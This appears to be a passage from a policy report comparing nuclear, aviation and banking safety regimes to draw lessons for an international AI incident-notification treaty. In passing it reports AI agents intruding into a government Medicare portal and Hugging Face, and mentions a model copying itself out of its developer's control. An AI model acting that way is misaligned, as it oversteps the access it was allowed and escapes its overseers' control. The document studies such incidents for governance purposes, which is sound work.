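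Domestic law is least able to settle matters between the two developer states, the United States and China. If either government makes its own companies slow down for safety tests, it has no assurance that the other will do the same. Each may therefore hold back on rules it would otherwise want, for fear of falling behind. To remove that fear, they would need an agreement and a way to check that both are following it.

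Some gaps would be easy to close without a treaty. For example, California could amend SB 53 to make developers warn foreign victims directly. But legislators have little reason to pass such an amendment unless foreign governments offer something in return, because the companies that would object are in California and the people who would benefit cannot vote there.

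## Nuclear accidents and the duty to notify other states

In 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, governments adopted a treaty that obliges them to warn each other about nuclear accidents. They had rejected the idea after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, they declined to tighten their treaty on reactor safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body through which states cooperate on nuclear energy, existed throughout, so its existence alone cannot explain why they agreed in 1986.

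### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misjudged the situation and cut its flow to a trickle. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that without human failures the accident "would have been a minor incident". Very little radiation escaped, and no other country suffered harm.

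The reforms after the Three Mile Island accident were mostly domestic. The US regulator changed its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and within nine months the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at their plants, according to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, recommended two international conventions, one on notifying other states of an accident and one on helping a state that has had one, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*. The agency's board, on which member governments sit, rejected both because it thought clear guidelines would suffice. The guidelines, which were not binding, came out in 1984 and 1985, as Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* (1987) records.

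The accident did help start a voluntary exchange of incident reports. The IAEA had long wanted one, but had met objections that the information was confidential or proprietary. A record of frequent faults in one type of reactor could embarrass its manufacturer. The OECD's nuclear agency began a trial in January 1980, and the IAEA opened the system to its own members in 1983. By April 1997 the database held 2,522 reports. AI companies have similar reasons not to share incident reports, so this precedent is encouraging, although the exchange began only after a serious accident and took several more years to open to IAEA members.

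### Five months from detection to treaty

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 01:24 on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. The radioactive cloud reached Sweden on 27 April, and some automatic measuring stations recorded it that day, but the alarm came only the next morning, when workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant set off the radiation monitors at the gate after walking across open ground. The managers suspected their own reactors and sent about 800 people away, according to Kyiv Post.

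The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) gives the timetable for the rest of the day. The institute heard from Forsmark at about 10:00. Other Swedish sites, Finland and Denmark soon reported raised radiation levels, so Forsmark was not the cause. The defence research institute learned of the readings at 12:15 and analysed an air filter from Stockholm. The proportions of radioactive substances on it could only have come from a reactor accident. Wind data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union, and by about 13:00 the Swedes had listed five possible sites, including Chernobyl.

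That evening the Soviet news agency Tass announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor. According to UPI (1986), the White House said it had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels.

Swedish farmers had to keep cows indoors where the grass was contaminated. In the worst areas, many reindeer had more than 10,000 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram of meat, over thirty times the limit for sale. Foreign governments could therefore show voters what they had been exposed to because the Soviet Union had stayed silent.

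The IAEA's drafting record, *Measures to strengthen international co-operation in nuclear safety and radiological protection* (1986), shows that experts from 62 states wrote both of Eklund's conventions in under four weeks.

| Date | Days since explosion | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 1986 | 2 | Sweden detects the accident and the Soviet Union admits it | Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection; UPI |
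| 21 May | 25 | The IAEA's board decides to convene experts to draft the conventions | IAEA |
| 21 July to 15 August | 86 to 111 | The experts write and approve both drafts | IAEA |
| 26 September | 153 | The IAEA's members adopt the conventions and open them for signature | Watanabe |
| 27 October | 184 | The notification convention enters into force | Fischer |
| 26 February 1987 | 306 | The assistance convention enters into force | Fischer |

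The IAEA made this speed possible. Both sides of the Cold War were already members, so nobody had to negotiate over who would host the talks or who could attend. The agency had staff who knew both reactors and treaties, and its guidelines of 1984 and 1985 gave the experts a starting point. Without the agency, governments would probably have needed years to set up a forum that Moscow and Washington both trusted.

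But the agency had offered much the same thing after Three Mile Island. In 1986 the harm had crossed borders, and the Soviet Union was willing to cooperate. That August, its experts went to Vienna and spoke frankly about most of the reactor's defects, which Fischer calls a dramatic change of attitude.

The drafters also could not agree on whether the duty should cover accidents with nuclear weapons, so they left these out. Many states wanted them included, but the American expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to them until the day before the talks ended. The compromise was a separate article under which states "may" give notice of other nuclear accidents. China, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union indicated that they would do so voluntarily. An AI treaty would face the same problem with military systems. A similar article is one way around it, though each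 government would then decide whether to report incidents involving its own military.

### What the notification convention requires

The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces the text, which is only a few pages long. A state has to notify others when all of these conditions hold:

- An accident involves a facility or activity on the convention's list, such as a reactor, a reprocessing plant or a shipment of nuclear fuel. It counts whether the state or a private company runs it.
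- Radioactive material escapes or is likely to.
- The material has crossed a border or may do so.
- It could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state.

The convention does not name anyone to judge whether these conditions hold, so the state where the accident happened has to decide, just when it has most reason to play the accident down. Italy's expert objected to this in the final session and argued that the duty to notify should apply until it is clear that the accident will not affect other states. Switzerland's expert added that countries would read "radiological safety significance" very differently. After Chernobyl, European governments had set such different limits for food that people in one country could eat strawberries that another rejected.

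Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed a better rule, under which a state would have to notify others of any accident that led it to take emergency measures to protect its own people. Such measures are much easier to check than a wind forecast, because a government would struggle to hide the evacuation of a town. Some experts thought the proposal went beyond what the board had asked them to write, and it failed.

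Once the duty applies, the state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and where. The text sets no deadline in hours. The state must then promptly supply details, including the cause, the size and height of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and any protective measures. It only has to report what it knows at the time, but must send updates as it learns more. The IAEA passes the initial warning on to its members and to any other state that may be affected. Each party must also name a contact point that is always available.

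If a state stays silent, very little happens. The convention gives the IAEA no power to investigate and sets no penalty. An affected state can ask for consultations and, after a year, take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. But a state can opt out of both when it joins. France also told the drafters that, in its view, states implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger their national security. (Compensation is a matter for separate treaties, which a later section covers.)

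The convention therefore reaches the third level of coordination, agreed duties, but not the fourth. A voluntary scheme goes further in some respects. In 1990 the IAEA introduced a seven-level scale for nuclear events, and the 25 states that had adopted it by the end of that year undertook to report any event at level 2 or above within 24 hours, even if it affected no other country. Governments may have accepted these terms because nobody could take them to court for breaking them.

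### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance found in spent nuclear fuel. No state had reported a release. In early October, members told the IAEA what they were measuring, and the agency asked other European countries for their readings. It shared the results with governments on 13 October through its emergency information system, and they were later leaked, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The system worked, but the agency got its information from the affected states rather than from the state where the release occurred.

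Several regulators used weather data to trace the ruthenium cloud to an area between the Volga and the Urals, according to *Release of Ruthenium-106* by ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators. On 20 November, Russia's own weather service reported ruthenium pollution at 986 times the usual background near the Mayak nuclear complex in the southern Urals. The next day, the state nuclear company Rosatom denied any incident, according to *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017).

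A Russian institute set up an international commission, which met in January and April 2018 but reached no joint conclusion about the source of the 2017 ruthenium release. European regulators asked for permission to take measurements on site but did not get it. Scientists continued to investigate from abroad. A study described in Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) found that the likely cause was an accident at Mayak during the reprocessing of spent fuel, which Mayak and Russian officials still denied. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, compared stable isotopes on air filters and found that they fitted civilian rather than military activity.

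Even if Mayak was the source, it is unclear whether Russia broke the convention. The convention covers reprocessing plants and the cloud crossed many borders, but the concentrations over Europe were too low to endanger the public, so Russia could have argued that the release had no safety significance for other states. On Italy's reading, the duty would have applied anyway, because nobody could have known on the first day how far the material would spread or how much would reach the ground.

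The case also casts doubt on the claim, which Fischer reports with apparent approval, that the two-day delay over Chernobyl proved the need for a binding convention. A binding convention was in force in 2017, yet Europe got no warning. But this is only one, mild case, and a government might behave differently after a large accident that it could not hide.

### Peer review and the limits reached after Fukushima

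The 1986 conventions apply after an accident has happened. The treaty on preventing accidents, IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), took much longer. Governments adopted it on 17 June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it entered into force in October 1996. One reason for the extra wait was that it needed the consent of 22 states, including 17 with a working reactor, while the notification convention needed only three. The reactor requirement prevented countries without nuclear power from bringing the treaty into force among themselves. An AI safety treaty would need a similar rule, since it would do little without the United States and China.

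The convention covers civilian reactors on land and leaves responsibility for them with the state that has jurisdiction. Each party must license and inspect its plants and have a nuclear regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. It must also review its existing reactors and make urgent improvements where necessary. If it cannot bring a plant up to standard, it must shut the plant down as soon as practically possible.

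The convention checks compliance through peer review. At least every three years, each party submits a report on how it has met its obligations, and the other parties question it at a meeting. A government that has neglected its regulator has to explain this to people who know the subject. This goes further than the third level, but each government writes its own report, and the convention has no penalty for a bad one, so the only consequence is embarrassment. The drafters also declined to make the IAEA's detailed safety standards mandatory, so reviewers can measure a country only against general duties.

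Since 1983 the IAEA has sent teams of experts, by invitation, to spend about three weeks at a power station and recommend improvements. By the end of 1995 they had reviewed 69 plants in 28 countries. Fischer calls such missions influential, but their advice is not binding, and the agency's board gave up the idea of safety inspections in 1976. In reactor safety, the agency's role is mostly advisory. People who call for an "IAEA for AI", a proposal examined in a later section, may be thinking instead of its inspectors for nuclear weapons material.

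After Fukushima, governments had to decide whether to go further. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns there, and more than 160,000 people had to flee, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015). The IAEA's members first adopted a non-binding action plan. In December 2013, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety. World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* explains that the new text would also have applied the safety standards for new plants to old ones.

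The United States and Russia opposed an amendment to toughen a nuclear safety pact. An American official said in Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* that ratifying an amendment would have distracted governments from getting every country to take part. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, thought the opposition was mainly political, because some governments would have struggled to get the change through their parliaments. Many also feared the cost of refitting old reactors.

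On 9 February 2015, the convention's 77 parties unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It contains principles from the Swiss proposal, but only as a political commitment. Wanner called the result "a success for nuclear safety worldwide" in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes him as saying that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved".

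The three accidents fit the incentive example in the previous section fairly well. After Three Mile Island, a duty to warn would have been a small burden, but no foreign government had been hurt and few saw a need for it. After Chernobyl, the burden was still small, and many foreign governments had been hurt. The Swiss amendment would have been expensive because owners of old reactors would have had to rebuild parts of them, and most of the harm from Fukushima had fallen on Japan. Another possible explanation is that states had already filled the obvious gaps in the law by 2011, and three accidents are too few to show which explanation is right.

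### How INPO became the model for WANO

After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators in many countries understood that a similar accident at home could end their industry, even if it happened at another company's plant. This gave them their own reason to watch each other. In the United States, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do so. Its staff evaluated members' plants in detail and compared their performance, so a company that ran its plant badly would look bad to its peers. INPO also circulated incident reports so that others could avoid the same mistakes.

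Chernobyl showed that plants abroad were also a threat. In May 1989, operators met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which copied INPO's evaluations, data sharing and common standards. WANO now has more than 120 members with over 430 reactors, according to INPO's *Our history*. Strictly speaking, it falls outside the four levels of coordination because its members are operators, not governments. But it needed no ratification, and Soviet operators took part from the beginning.

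It is hard to measure how much this has improved safety. Writing in 1997, Fischer found that no serious accident had occurred in OECD countries, or in developing countries with nuclear plants, since Three Mile Island. The Fukushima accident happened fourteen years later in Japan, where WANO has one of its four regional centres.

AI companies also suffer from each other's accidents, as the public reaction to OpenAI's intrusions showed. They could form a similar association without waiting for a treaty. But they compete far more directly than American power companies did in 1979, when most sold electricity in separate areas. A rival that examined a company's agents closely enough to judge their safety might also learn how to build better ones.

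### What carries over to AI

Much of the notification convention would need little rewriting to cover AI incidents. Watanabe reported in 1987 that the UN Environment Programme had already proposed similar conventions for chemical accidents. The convention requires contact points that are continuously available, and none had been made public for the US-China channel two months after it was created. OpenAI's reason for delaying its email to Australia was that it wanted to understand the facts first. Under the convention, a state reports what it knows and sends updates later, so incomplete facts would not be a reason to wait. The IAEA must also warn any state that may be affected, so under a similar rule for AI, a country like Australia would not depend on a private arrangement between two larger countries.

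The main difference is that other states can detect a nuclear accident. Radioactive material drifts across borders, and its composition helps identify its source. After an alarm at a gate, Swedish scientists took about three hours to list five Soviet sites as possible sources. Even the much fainter ruthenium cloud was traced to one region. A government that hides a large nuclear accident can expect to be found out, so it gains little by staying silent. In terms of the earlier example, the probability *p* of noticing a breach is high.

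The chance that outsiders will detect an AI incident and trace it to its source is often low. Services Australia noticed nothing in the 83 days before OpenAI wrote to it. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but the public learned from OpenAI whose agents they were. Some effects are easy to see, such as Grok's images on X. An intrusion may also leave traces, but these can lead to a rented server rather than to the company that trained the model.

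Governments could improve their chances of detecting AI incidents that other states do not report. Sweden built its network of air filters to detect nuclear weapons tests, and in 1986 the network also picked up fallout from Chernobyl. National cyber agencies already look for intrusions, and they could compare what they find. Still, European inspectors did not get into Russia's Mayak nuclear plant after Europe measured radioactive ruthenium in the air in 2017, and evidence about a model's behaviour would usually be easier to dispute than radiation measurements.

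The trigger for notification would also be harder to define for AI incidents than for nuclear accidents, where the wording is vague even though radiation can be measured. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) praises the IAEA's standard classification of incidents because officials can understand a report without first arguing over its terms. Mengesha points out that AI harms often lack such clear categories. Psychological harm may build up slowly, and a model may copy itself out of a company's control without doing anything further.

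The trigger that Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed in 1986 might suit AI better than the one the drafters chose. A state would have to notify others when its government or one of its companies takes emergency measures because of an incident, such as withdrawing a model or halting a training run. These measures are easier to identify than the eventual harm, and the trigger would also cover some near misses. However, a company could avoid triggering the duty by doing nothing, and the rule would not have led to notification of the Medicare intrusion before OpenAI found it.

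A government can pass on only what it knows. This weakness of the US-China channel is less serious for nuclear power, because nuclear plants are large, few, licensed and inspected. An AI company can run an agent for weeks without any official knowing about it, and nobody inspects a stolen copy of a model. A duty to notify other states of AI incidents would therefore depend on domestic rules that make companies look for incidents and report them, with a lower reporting threshold than California's.

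## Aviation accidents and shared safety standards

Governments can refuse to let another country's airlines land if that country neglects them, whereas a country that neglects its nuclear reactors can keep them running for years, whatever its neighbours think. Because of this threat, aviation has reached the fourth level of coordination, checks with consequences, which the nuclear treaties never reached. The process took more than half a century and several crashes.

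### The rules that apply before a crash

Governments signed the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, known as the Chicago Convention, on 7 December 1944, and it entered into force in April 1947. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal that now has 193 member states. Governments wanted common rules because they expected air travel to grow after the war, not because of any single accident.

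Each state controls the airspace above its territory, and a foreign airline needs its permission to run scheduled flights there. The convention covers civil aircraft only, and sets these conditions for international flights:

- Every aircraft is on the register of exactly one state and displays its registration marks. Other states can ask who owns it.
- The state of registry issues or validates a certificate that the aircraft is fit to fly, and licences for the crew.
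- Other states must accept these documents if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards.

The last condition is a form of mutual recognition, in which one state accepts another's safety approval in place of its own. Without it, an aircraft might need a separate approval from every country on its route.

ICAO's Council, made up of 36 elected states, adopts the standards and publishes them as annexes to the convention. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) sets out how a change to an annex becomes binding. The change takes effect within three months, or after a longer period that ICAO's Council chooses, unless a majority of member states object. As with the 2024 amendments to the health regulations, states that don't object are treated as consenting, so the change doesn't have to wait for dozens of parliaments to approve it.

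A state may still depart from a standard if it finds the standard impracticable or thinks it needs a different rule, but it must notify ICAO immediately, and ICAO then informs all the other states. Departing from a standard can restrict international flights. Other states need not recognise a certificate that rests on requirements below the minimum, and an aircraft whose certificate lists a standard it fails to meet can enter a foreign country only with that country's permission.

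### How an accident investigation works

Annex 13 sets out how to investigate accidents. It dates from 1951, and the current edition is ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024). Suppose an aircraft designed and built by an American company, registered in Kenya and flown by a Kenyan airline, crashes in Thailand. Thailand is the "state of occurrence", which corresponds to the affected state in an AI incident. The United States is the state of design and manufacture, much like the developer state. Kenya is the state of registry and of the operator.

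Thailand leads the investigation, though it can delegate the work to another state or a regional body. Over the high seas, where there is no state of occurrence, the state of registry leads. The main steps for a large aircraft are as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | Thailand tells Kenya, the United States and ICAO | "With a minimum of delay", even if information is incomplete | Standard |
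| Background information | Kenya and the United States send Thailand what they have on the aircraft and crew | As soon as possible | Standard |
| Preliminary report | Thailand publishes the established facts | 30 days | Recommendation, for accidents that attract great public attention |
| Comments on the draft report | Kenya and the United States | Usually 30 days, or 60 on request | Standard |
| Final report | Thailand publishes it | 12 months if possible, otherwise a progress statement every anniversary | Standard |
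| Reply to safety recommendations | Any state that receives one | 90 days | Standard |

A state that receives a recommendation has to answer it but can refuse to follow it, as long as it gives reasons.

Kenya and the United States may each appoint a representative to the investigation, with advisers from the airline and the manufacturer. The representatives and advisers can examine the wreck, help read the flight recorders, see all the relevant evidence and join the discussion of causes. A country whose citizens died has weaker rights. It can send an expert to visit the scene, receive the facts that Thailand releases and get a copy of the final report.

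The annex also covers near misses. A "serious incident" is one that had a high probability of becoming an accident, and the state of occurrence must investigate it if the aircraft's maximum mass is over 2,250 kilograms. If that state doesn't know about the incident, the state of registry or of the operator must tell it. Australia likewise didn't know for 83 days that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal.

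The only purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents. Thailand must keep it separate from any court case about blame or liability. It can release cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes only if the benefits outweigh the likely damage to future investigations, because pilots will say less if they expect the police to read their statements. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two often need opposite designs.

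Leaving blame out of accident reports probably also helps governments cooperate. The American representative has less reason to obstruct a report that does not decide whether Boeing has to pay. Victims can still sue, and separate treaties cover what airlines owe them, as a later section explains.

### Ratings, audits and banned airlines

The convention left each state to supervise its own airlines, and for decades nobody systematically checked whether it did. On 25 January 1990, Avianca Flight 52, a Colombian airliner, ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then began assessing whether foreign regulators followed ICAO's standards, according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016). Its inspectors visited 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to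 the United States. Their findings led the FAA to make the programme permanent in August 1992, and in 1994 the agency decided to publish the results.

The FAA rates each country's aviation regulator, not individual airlines. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists the criteria, which include the country's aviation laws, its inspectors' training and whether the regulator resolves the problems it finds. Countries that meet ICAO's standards are in Category 1, and the others are in Category 2. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that when the FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing US flights but not add new ones. Costa Rica was back in Category 1 by April 2025, according to a rating list in FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

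The American ratings of other states' safety oversight were a domestic measure by one large market, but they used a shared standard, and ICAO soon built on the idea. ICAO started voluntary assessments in 1996 and made safety audits compulsory for all its members in January 1999. The American ratings were one of the reasons, because they had shown that outsiders could check a state's oversight and that the results could be alarming.

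ICAO audits cannot close an airport or stop a flight. The consequences come from states that read the results. In 2015, after an ICAO audit found serious problems in Thailand, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA downgraded the country that December. This is market-access enforcement, which means keeping out firms or products from states that do not meet an agreed standard. (Some people want to certify AI jurisdictions in a similar way, which a later section examines.)

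Europe took a similar approach after a charter jet of the Egyptian company Flash Airlines crashed into the Red Sea on 3 January 2004. All 148 people on board died, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had banned the airline in 2002 over safety problems, but the passengers had no easy way to know this. The EU passed a law in 2005 that created a common list of banned airlines, and published the first list in 2006.

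The European Commission updated the EU Air Safety List for the 48th time in June 2026. *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) counts 154 banned airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries whose regulators do not supervise them adequately. An airline may therefore lose access to Europe because its government supervises airlines poorly, which gives it a reason to press for better regulation. In the same update, the Commission removed all Kyrgyz airlines, citing 20 years of progress in the country's oversight. The ban may have encouraged that progress, but the progress was slow.

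### Aircraft tracking after MH370

Sometimes one accident leads to a new standard for everyone. On 8 March 2014, Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 disappeared on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. Air traffic controllers lost track of it within an hour, but satellite signals later showed that it had kept flying for hours. Searchers did not know where in the Indian Ocean to look.

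In November 2015, 20 months after the accident, ICAO's Council adopted a standard that requires airlines to track large passenger aircraft over the ocean at least every 15 minutes. The standard applied from November 2018, three years later. In March 2016 the Council also required new large aircraft to send their position automatically every minute when in distress, but it later postponed this rule from 2021 to 2025.

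Conditions for a shared standard were unusually good. ICAO already had an annex on aircraft operations to amend, and many aircraft already carried suitable equipment. Investigators had already recommended more regular position reports after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and its recorders lay on the seabed for nearly two years. All countries wanted to avoid losing aircraft. In the terms of the earlier incentive example, the burden was small, and each state protected its own passengers by complying.

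### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are aviation's closest parallel to a cross-border AI harm. An American company sold the plane worldwide, its home regulator approved it, and faulty software contributed to the deaths of 346 people in two other countries.

The software, called MCAS, was supposed to lower the aircraft's nose if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, so if that sensor failed, MCAS could keep pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it up. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and it did not fully understand how much control over the aircraft Boeing had given MCAS. When the first aircraft crashed, the pilots' manual did not explain the system.

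| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air Flight 610 crashes off Indonesia, killing 189 people |
| 7 November 2018 | The FAA orders airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual |
| December 2018 | An internal FAA analysis estimates that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixes it |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people |
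| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the aircraft, while the FAA tells other regulators that it is airworthy |
| 12 March 2019 | The EU grounds the aircraft |
| 13 March 2019 | The United States grounds the aircraft |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA clears a modified version to fly |
| 27 December 2020 | A US law reforming aircraft certification takes effect |
| 27 January 2021 | The EU clears the modified aircraft |
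| 2 December 2021 | China approves the modifications |

The FAA's estimate became public only in December 2019, when a congressional committee released it. As with the Medicare intrusion, people in the developer state knew about a danger before the people it threatened did.

ICAO could not ground the aircraft, so each government had to decide for itself. Before this, many regulators had followed the FAA's lead on American aircraft. China grounded it two days before the United States did, and most other major markets had also stopped flights by the time the FAA reversed its position. The FAA cited new satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents.

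Trust in American certification recovered slowly. Ethiopia sent its flight recorders to investigators in France rather than the United States. European officials insisted on their own design review and test flights, and took ten weeks longer than the FAA to clear the modified aircraft. China took more than a year longer than the FAA, though poor relations with Washington may have contributed.

The main reform was domestic. Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems like MCAS, gave the FAA more control over the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf, and protected whistleblowers. Experts from nine other aviation authorities had joined a 2019 review of the 737 MAX's certification, but they could only recommend changes.

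Foreign passengers benefited from this US law because every new Boeing needs American approval. China and Europe also gave them some protection because both are large markets that could keep the aircraft out. European engineers could check Boeing's work because they also certify Airbus aircraft. Ethiopia could ground its own fleet, but that alone would hardly have forced Boeing to redesign anything. To have similar influence over an AI company, a country would need a market that the company wants to keep and people who can test its models.

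The investigation rules worked less evenly. Indonesia published its final report in October 2019, just within the 12 months. Ethiopia took until December 2022. American investigators complained that the report left out their latest comments, which Annex 13 entitled them to have attached, and published the comments themselves.

### When the investigating state shot the aircraft down

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran initially blamed a technical fault, then admitted the shootdown three days later. Because the crash happened in Iran, Annex 13 put Iran in charge of investigating its own armed forces' actions.

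French investigators could not read the flight recorders until July 2020. In its final report, in March 2021, Iran blamed an error by an air defence crew, and Canada and Ukraine rejected the report as incomplete. Canada had lost dozens of citizens, but as a state with victims it had only limited rights in the investigation. Iran could have delegated the investigation, as Ukraine did in 2014 after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over its territory. The Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens, took over that investigation.

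The problem is wider than Iran. The law firm DAC Beachcroft observes that investigations can slow or narrow when the state's own bodies are involved, and that many cases with a security dimension never lead to a full public report. ICAO acknowledged in March 2026 that states had ended some investigations early or handed them to other organisations, and that some investigations never produced a report.

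On 27 March 2026, ICAO's Council adopted an amendment to Annex 13 that applies only from November 2028. Under its new guidance, a state with a conflict of interest may delegate the investigation or invite ICAO or other states to observe it, but the state under suspicion decides whether to do either. The amendment also makes it clearer that investigators must have unrestricted access to the evidence. *The Case Timeline*, from the victims' campaign site PS752 Justice, credits the amendment to six years of work by the victims' families, with support from Canada.

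The states that lost citizens have also tried to hold Iran responsible. In January 2024, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought a case before ICAO's Council, which can settle disputes under the convention. They accused Iran of breaking the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council decided on 17 March 2025 that it had jurisdiction. Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice a month later in its *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2025), and the appeal paused the case before the Council. The four states filed their answer on 27 March 2026, as Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported, so the parties were still arguing about whether the Council could hear the case more than six years after the crash.

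### A licence, a register and a wreck

If something like Annex 13 had covered AI in June 2026, the United States would have had to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion as soon as it knew. Australia would have led the investigation, with an American representative and advisers from OpenAI taking part. Australia would also have had a right to the evidence and would normally have published a report within a year. But these rules depend on three things that aviation has and AI lacks.

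An aircraft needs a certificate, which governments can refuse or withdraw, before it can carry anyone abroad. AI has no equivalent licence that one state issues and others recognise. The duty to investigate an aviation accident also depends partly on such approvals. The 2024 edition of Annex 13 applies to remotely piloted aircraft from 26 November 2026, but only to those with a certificate of airworthiness or an authorised operator. OpenAI's agents were running in internal tests and had no comparable approval that Australia could have challenged.

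There is also no register of AI agents. The marks on an aircraft's tail identify one state and one owner, but an agent that enters a government website carries no such marks. A model can run as thousands of copies in several countries at once, and once somebody publishes its weights, no state can track every copy. A register might work for the largest developers' own agents, but it would miss stolen models.

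Finally, an AI incident usually leaves no wreckage, and the best evidence is in the company's logs, which an affected state cannot secure as it would a crash site. Even with full access, investigators may struggle to establish why a model acted as it did. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, notes that tools for looking inside a model could not yet reliably explain its output. His proposal would give a government agency access to the system and power to require improvements. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend an independent board to investigate AI incidents, similar to those that investigate transport accidents.

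Investigators of AI incidents may have an advantage over air crash investigators because they can run the same model many times in a similar situation. Complete logs may also reveal more than a flight recorder. For example, METR could describe how OpenAI's agents had communicated because it had access to records of their behaviour. Investigators have these advantages only if the company keeps its logs and the old version of the model, and lets outsiders use them.

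It is also unclear which government would lead an investigation. A crash usually has one state of occurrence, whereas OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents. If dozens of governments investigated separately, they would all request the same logs. Annex 13 assigns crashes on the high seas to the state of registry, which suggests a similar rule for AI incidents. For OpenAI, the nearest equivalent is the United States. Other governments would then have to trust the United States to investigate one of its most important companies, and after the 737 MAX several of them preferred to make their own checks.

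## Bank failures and common rules without a treaty

Banks, like airlines, follow shared international standards, but the banking standards are not based on a treaty as aviation's are. Supervisors began writing them after a bank failure spread from Germany to New York in one day.

Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank in Cologne, had lost heavily on foreign exchange. The West German authorities closed it at 15:30 on 26 June 1974, when it was still morning in New York, and this time difference caused much of the harm to foreign banks.

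Suppose a London bank had agreed to sell Herstatt 25 million marks for $10 million. Banks settled each half of such a trade in the country that issued the currency, so the London bank paid the marks in Germany during the German working day and could not take them back. Herstatt was due to pay the dollars in New York a few hours later, through Chase Manhattan. But after the authorities closed Herstatt, Chase stopped sending dollars on its behalf, according to the Chicago Fed, one of America's regional central banks. Having received no dollars, the London bank could only join Herstatt's other creditors and hope to recover part of its money eventually.

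If Herstatt had closed before either side paid, the London bank could have sold its marks to somebody else. Even if the dollar had risen by 1% in the meantime, the bank would have lost only about $100,000.

The German authorities closed Herstatt, a German bank, at the end of their working day, and no agreement required them to consider the time in New York. About $200 million of Herstatt's trades were waiting to be settled, according to *Settlement risk in foreign exchange markets and CLS Bank* (Galati, 2002). But other banks in New York refused to pay anyone until they had confirmed that their own money had arrived, and the amount moving through the city's main transfer system fell by an estimated 60% over the next three days.

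### From Herstatt to Basel III

At the end of 1974, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up a committee of bank supervisors that became known as the Basel Committee. It first met in February 1975, less than eight months after Herstatt closed. The governors could act quickly partly because they already had a place to meet, the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland.

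The Basel Committee's first task was to decide who should supervise a bank that operates in several countries. The home supervisor is the authority where the bank has its head office, much like the developer state in an AI incident. A host supervisor is the authority in any other country where the bank has a branch or subsidiary. The Committee's 1975 paper, known as the Concordat, divided responsibility between them. For example, the home supervisor was mainly responsible for the solvency of a foreign branch, which is legally part of the parent bank, while the host supervisor was mainly responsible for a subsidiary, which is a separate company. According to the Committee's own history, one aim was that no bank should escape supervision.

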